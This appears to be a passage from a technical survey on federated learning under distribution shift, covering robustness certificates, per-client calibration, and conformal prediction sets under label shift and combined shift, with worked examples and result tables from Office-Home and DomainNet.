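The experiments simulated 1,000 clients with 1,000 images each, using CIFAR-10, SVHN, EMNIST and ImageNet. Clients differed by a random distortion of their images, by class proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration 0.4, or by both. In the test without a shift between networks, bounds computed from 500 clients held for 500 others, though the appendix gives these numbers as 100 and 400. One test of shifted networks used CIFAR-10 at eight resolutions, with high resolutions more common in the first network and low ones in the second, and a similar test varied colour intensity. The bounds held in both, as they did in separate tests of the Wasserstein version.

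These results confirm the theorems in settings that meet their assumptions. The experimenters generated the clients as independent draws and constructed both networks, so they could choose an ε that fitted. A developer would need a sample of clients from the second network to measure ε, and could usually use that sample to measure the error there directly.

Some developers could still find a reasonable value for the f-divergence version. A purchasing register may show what share of hospitals in another country use each make of scanner, and case counts show the hospitals' mix of diseases. There is no comparable record of the distance between image distributions. Developers can also start from the error they can tolerate. In the example above, a developer who can tolerate an average error of 20% learns that the share of difficult clients may rise to 25%, and can ask whether that is plausible.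 Najafi and colleagues warn that certificates may give "a false sense of robustness" if users do not check the assumptions about the shift.

### Confidence at a new client

A hospital may accept a classifier that makes errors if its confidence shows which answers to check. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration depends on the class mix, so a detector with correct probabilities in the first of the two clinics described earlier is far too confident about pneumonia in the second.

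Reweighting a classifier's predicted probabilities corrects for a new client's class mix under strict label shift, but not when a new scanner also changes the images. Personalisation adds further error because, as Jiang and Lin explain, a classifier trained on one client's skewed class mix easily becomes overconfident.

Pooled calibration figures can hide underconfidence at one client and overconfidence at another. Suppose a classifier always reports 80% confidence and gets 90% right at one client and 70% at another. If each client contributes the same number of images, the pooled accuracy is 80% and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. Experimenters should therefore measure calibration at each client separately.

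### Prediction sets under label shift

Conformal prediction replaces the classifier's single predicted class with a set of classes that contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It needs labelled calibration images that the model did not train on.

1. Give every calibration image a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to its true class.
2. Sort the N scores and take the one at position 0.9(N + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
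3. For a new image, include every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration images, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. An image with probabilities of 0.55 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.15 for fox gets the set {cat, dog}. The guarantee requires only that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It holds even if the model is inaccurate or uncalibrated. Independent images from one distribution are exchangeable.

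Label shift breaks the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction. If the threshold covers 98% of cats and 82% of dogs, coverage is 90% on a balanced set but falls to 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 82% = 83.6% at a client with 90% dogs. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, correct this by weighting each calibration score by its class's share at the new client divided by that class's share in the calibration data. The threshold then rises until it covers, say, 99% of cats and 89% of dogs, which brings coverage at that client back to 90%.

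*Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (Plassier, Makni and colleagues, 2023) applies this correction to federated learning. Its method, DP-FedCP, uses calibration images from all clients to help a client that has few. The clients compute the weighted threshold together through a version of federated averaging, with added noise for privacy. In the CIFAR-10 test, each of ten clients had 55% of its images in one class and 5% in each other class. The client that needed the prediction sets had 50 of the 5,000 calibration images. Coverage was closer to the 90% target with DP-FedCP than with a threshold computed from that client's images alone or from all clients' scores without weights.

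The guarantee requires P(x|y) to be the same at every client and the target client to be one of the participants. Domain shift violates the first condition. Suppose the client with 90% dogs has sketches, and the corrected threshold covers only 97% of cat sketches and 75% of dog sketches. The client's coverage is then 77%, even though every class weight is correct. A new hospital would violate the second condition, and it would also lack the labelled training images from which DP-FedCP estimates the class mix. Even for participants, the theoretical allowance for errors in that estimate includes a term of 6/√M for a client with M training images. At M = 100 this term is 60 percentage points, although coverage in the experiments was much better than that allows.

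*From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) handles uncertain class weights by constructing prediction sets from a region of plausible weights, but it still assumes strict label shift.

### Prediction sets when both factors change

Recent work on combined shift either proves a limit or adds an assumption. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a limit in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They require 90% coverage within every class and assume a large labelled source and unlimited unlabelled target images, with no restriction on how the source and target differ.

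A new hospital's X-rays may include a group of unusual images in which either all or none show pneumonia, with the unlabelled images identical in both cases. A rule that guarantees coverage of pneumonia in both cases must often include "pneumonia" in the prediction sets for these images, which makes the sets needlessly large if none of the images show it. Collecting more unlabelled images does not help. The theorem does not rule out guarantees under a known restriction such as strict label shift.

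Their experiments show that an average can hide a lot. They calibrated a CLIP classifier on Office-Home clipart and tested it on real-world photographs, with a target of 90%.

| Shift | Thresholds | Overall coverage | Coverage of the worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, clipart to real | One for all classes | 98.1% | 19.2% | 1.56 |
| Office-Home, clipart to real | One per class | 97.4% | 86.4% | 3.31 |
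| DomainNet, sketches to real | One for all classes | 97.2% | 45.6% | 4.88 |
| DomainNet, sketches to real | One per class | 94.5% | 61.7% | 13.93 |

A new client whose images were mostly from the worst Office-Home class would get about 19% coverage from a system with 98% coverage on the test set. Using a separate threshold for each class largely fixed this on Office-Home but not on DomainNet, where average coverage over the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%.

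Labels from the target solve the problem, but many are needed. To produce finite thresholds that cover all classes at once with 95% confidence, the method of Han and colleagues needs at least ln(0.05/(2C)) / ln(0.9) labelled images of each of C classes. Ten classes require 57 images each, and the 65 classes of Office-Home require 75 each, or 4,875 images. Office-Home's Art domain has only about 37 images per class in total.

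The alternative is to assume something about the change. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, derive lower bounds on coverage when the images within each class move by a bounded distance. As with the certificate, someone has to justify the assumed distance. Their method uses predicted labels on target images and loses less coverage under shift, but its prediction sets are larger. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) addresses unseen test distributions by learning from several sources. It notes that two earlier federated methods assume that test data come from the same mixture as the calibration data.

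It may suit federations better to make a weaker assumption, that a new client's data is some mixture of known groups. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) notes that coverage of at least 90% in every group implies at least 90% in any mixture of the groups. If the groups are domain-class pairs, this guarantee holds for a new client with any class mix and any blend of the known styles, without anyone having to estimate its proportions. A client that does not know an image's style can use each class's highest threshold across all styles, which makes its prediction sets larger. Each pair needs at least nine calibration images for a finite threshold. Office-Home has 260 pairs, and in Office-Home-LDS at β = 0.1 more than half of them have no images at any client, so the calibration images would have to come from elsewhere.

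*Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (Wen, Simeone and Xing, 2026) presents a federated method for mixtures of groups that the developer specifies in advance. Clients send compact summaries of their calibration scores to the server. The groups may overlap, so a developer could define them by scanner, diagnosis and age at once. The guarantee does not cover scanners that the developer did not include in the groups.

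### Which claims each kind of test supports

The four ways of building combined tests support different claims about clients. The last way has three rows in the table because artificial clients, large real populations and small groups of institutions are very different samples.

| Test | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-style set with uneven classes | Comparing methods on new images in the participating clients' styles, for the tested splits | An accuracy figure for a client outside the federation |
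| Resampled class mix in the test set | Accuracy under other class mixes when images within each class stay as tested; finding where adaptation fails | Accuracy in a new style |
| Held-out domain | Success or failure on the tested styles, with their own class mixes | Typical accuracy over new styles, or accuracy at a client with a different class mix |
| Clients built from image content | Comparing methods when clients differ in content | Accuracy at real institutions |
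| Many real clients, some held out at random | The share of new clients from the same population that will get adequate accuracy | Clients from another population, unless someone can justify a distance |
| A few real institutions | Success or failure at those institutions | How often the model will fail elsewhere |

EMNIST writers and iNaturalist-User-120k photographers number in the thousands, so experimenters can hold out enough of them to estimate a failure rate. The 48 test cameras of iWildCam are enough for a rough estimate, if they resemble the intended users' cameras. Medical image sets have far fewer clients. Fed-ISIC2019 has six, and the blood-cell study tests on one unseen hospital. A good result there is useful evidence about that hospital, but by the calculation above, it is compatible with failure at up to 95% of other hospitals.
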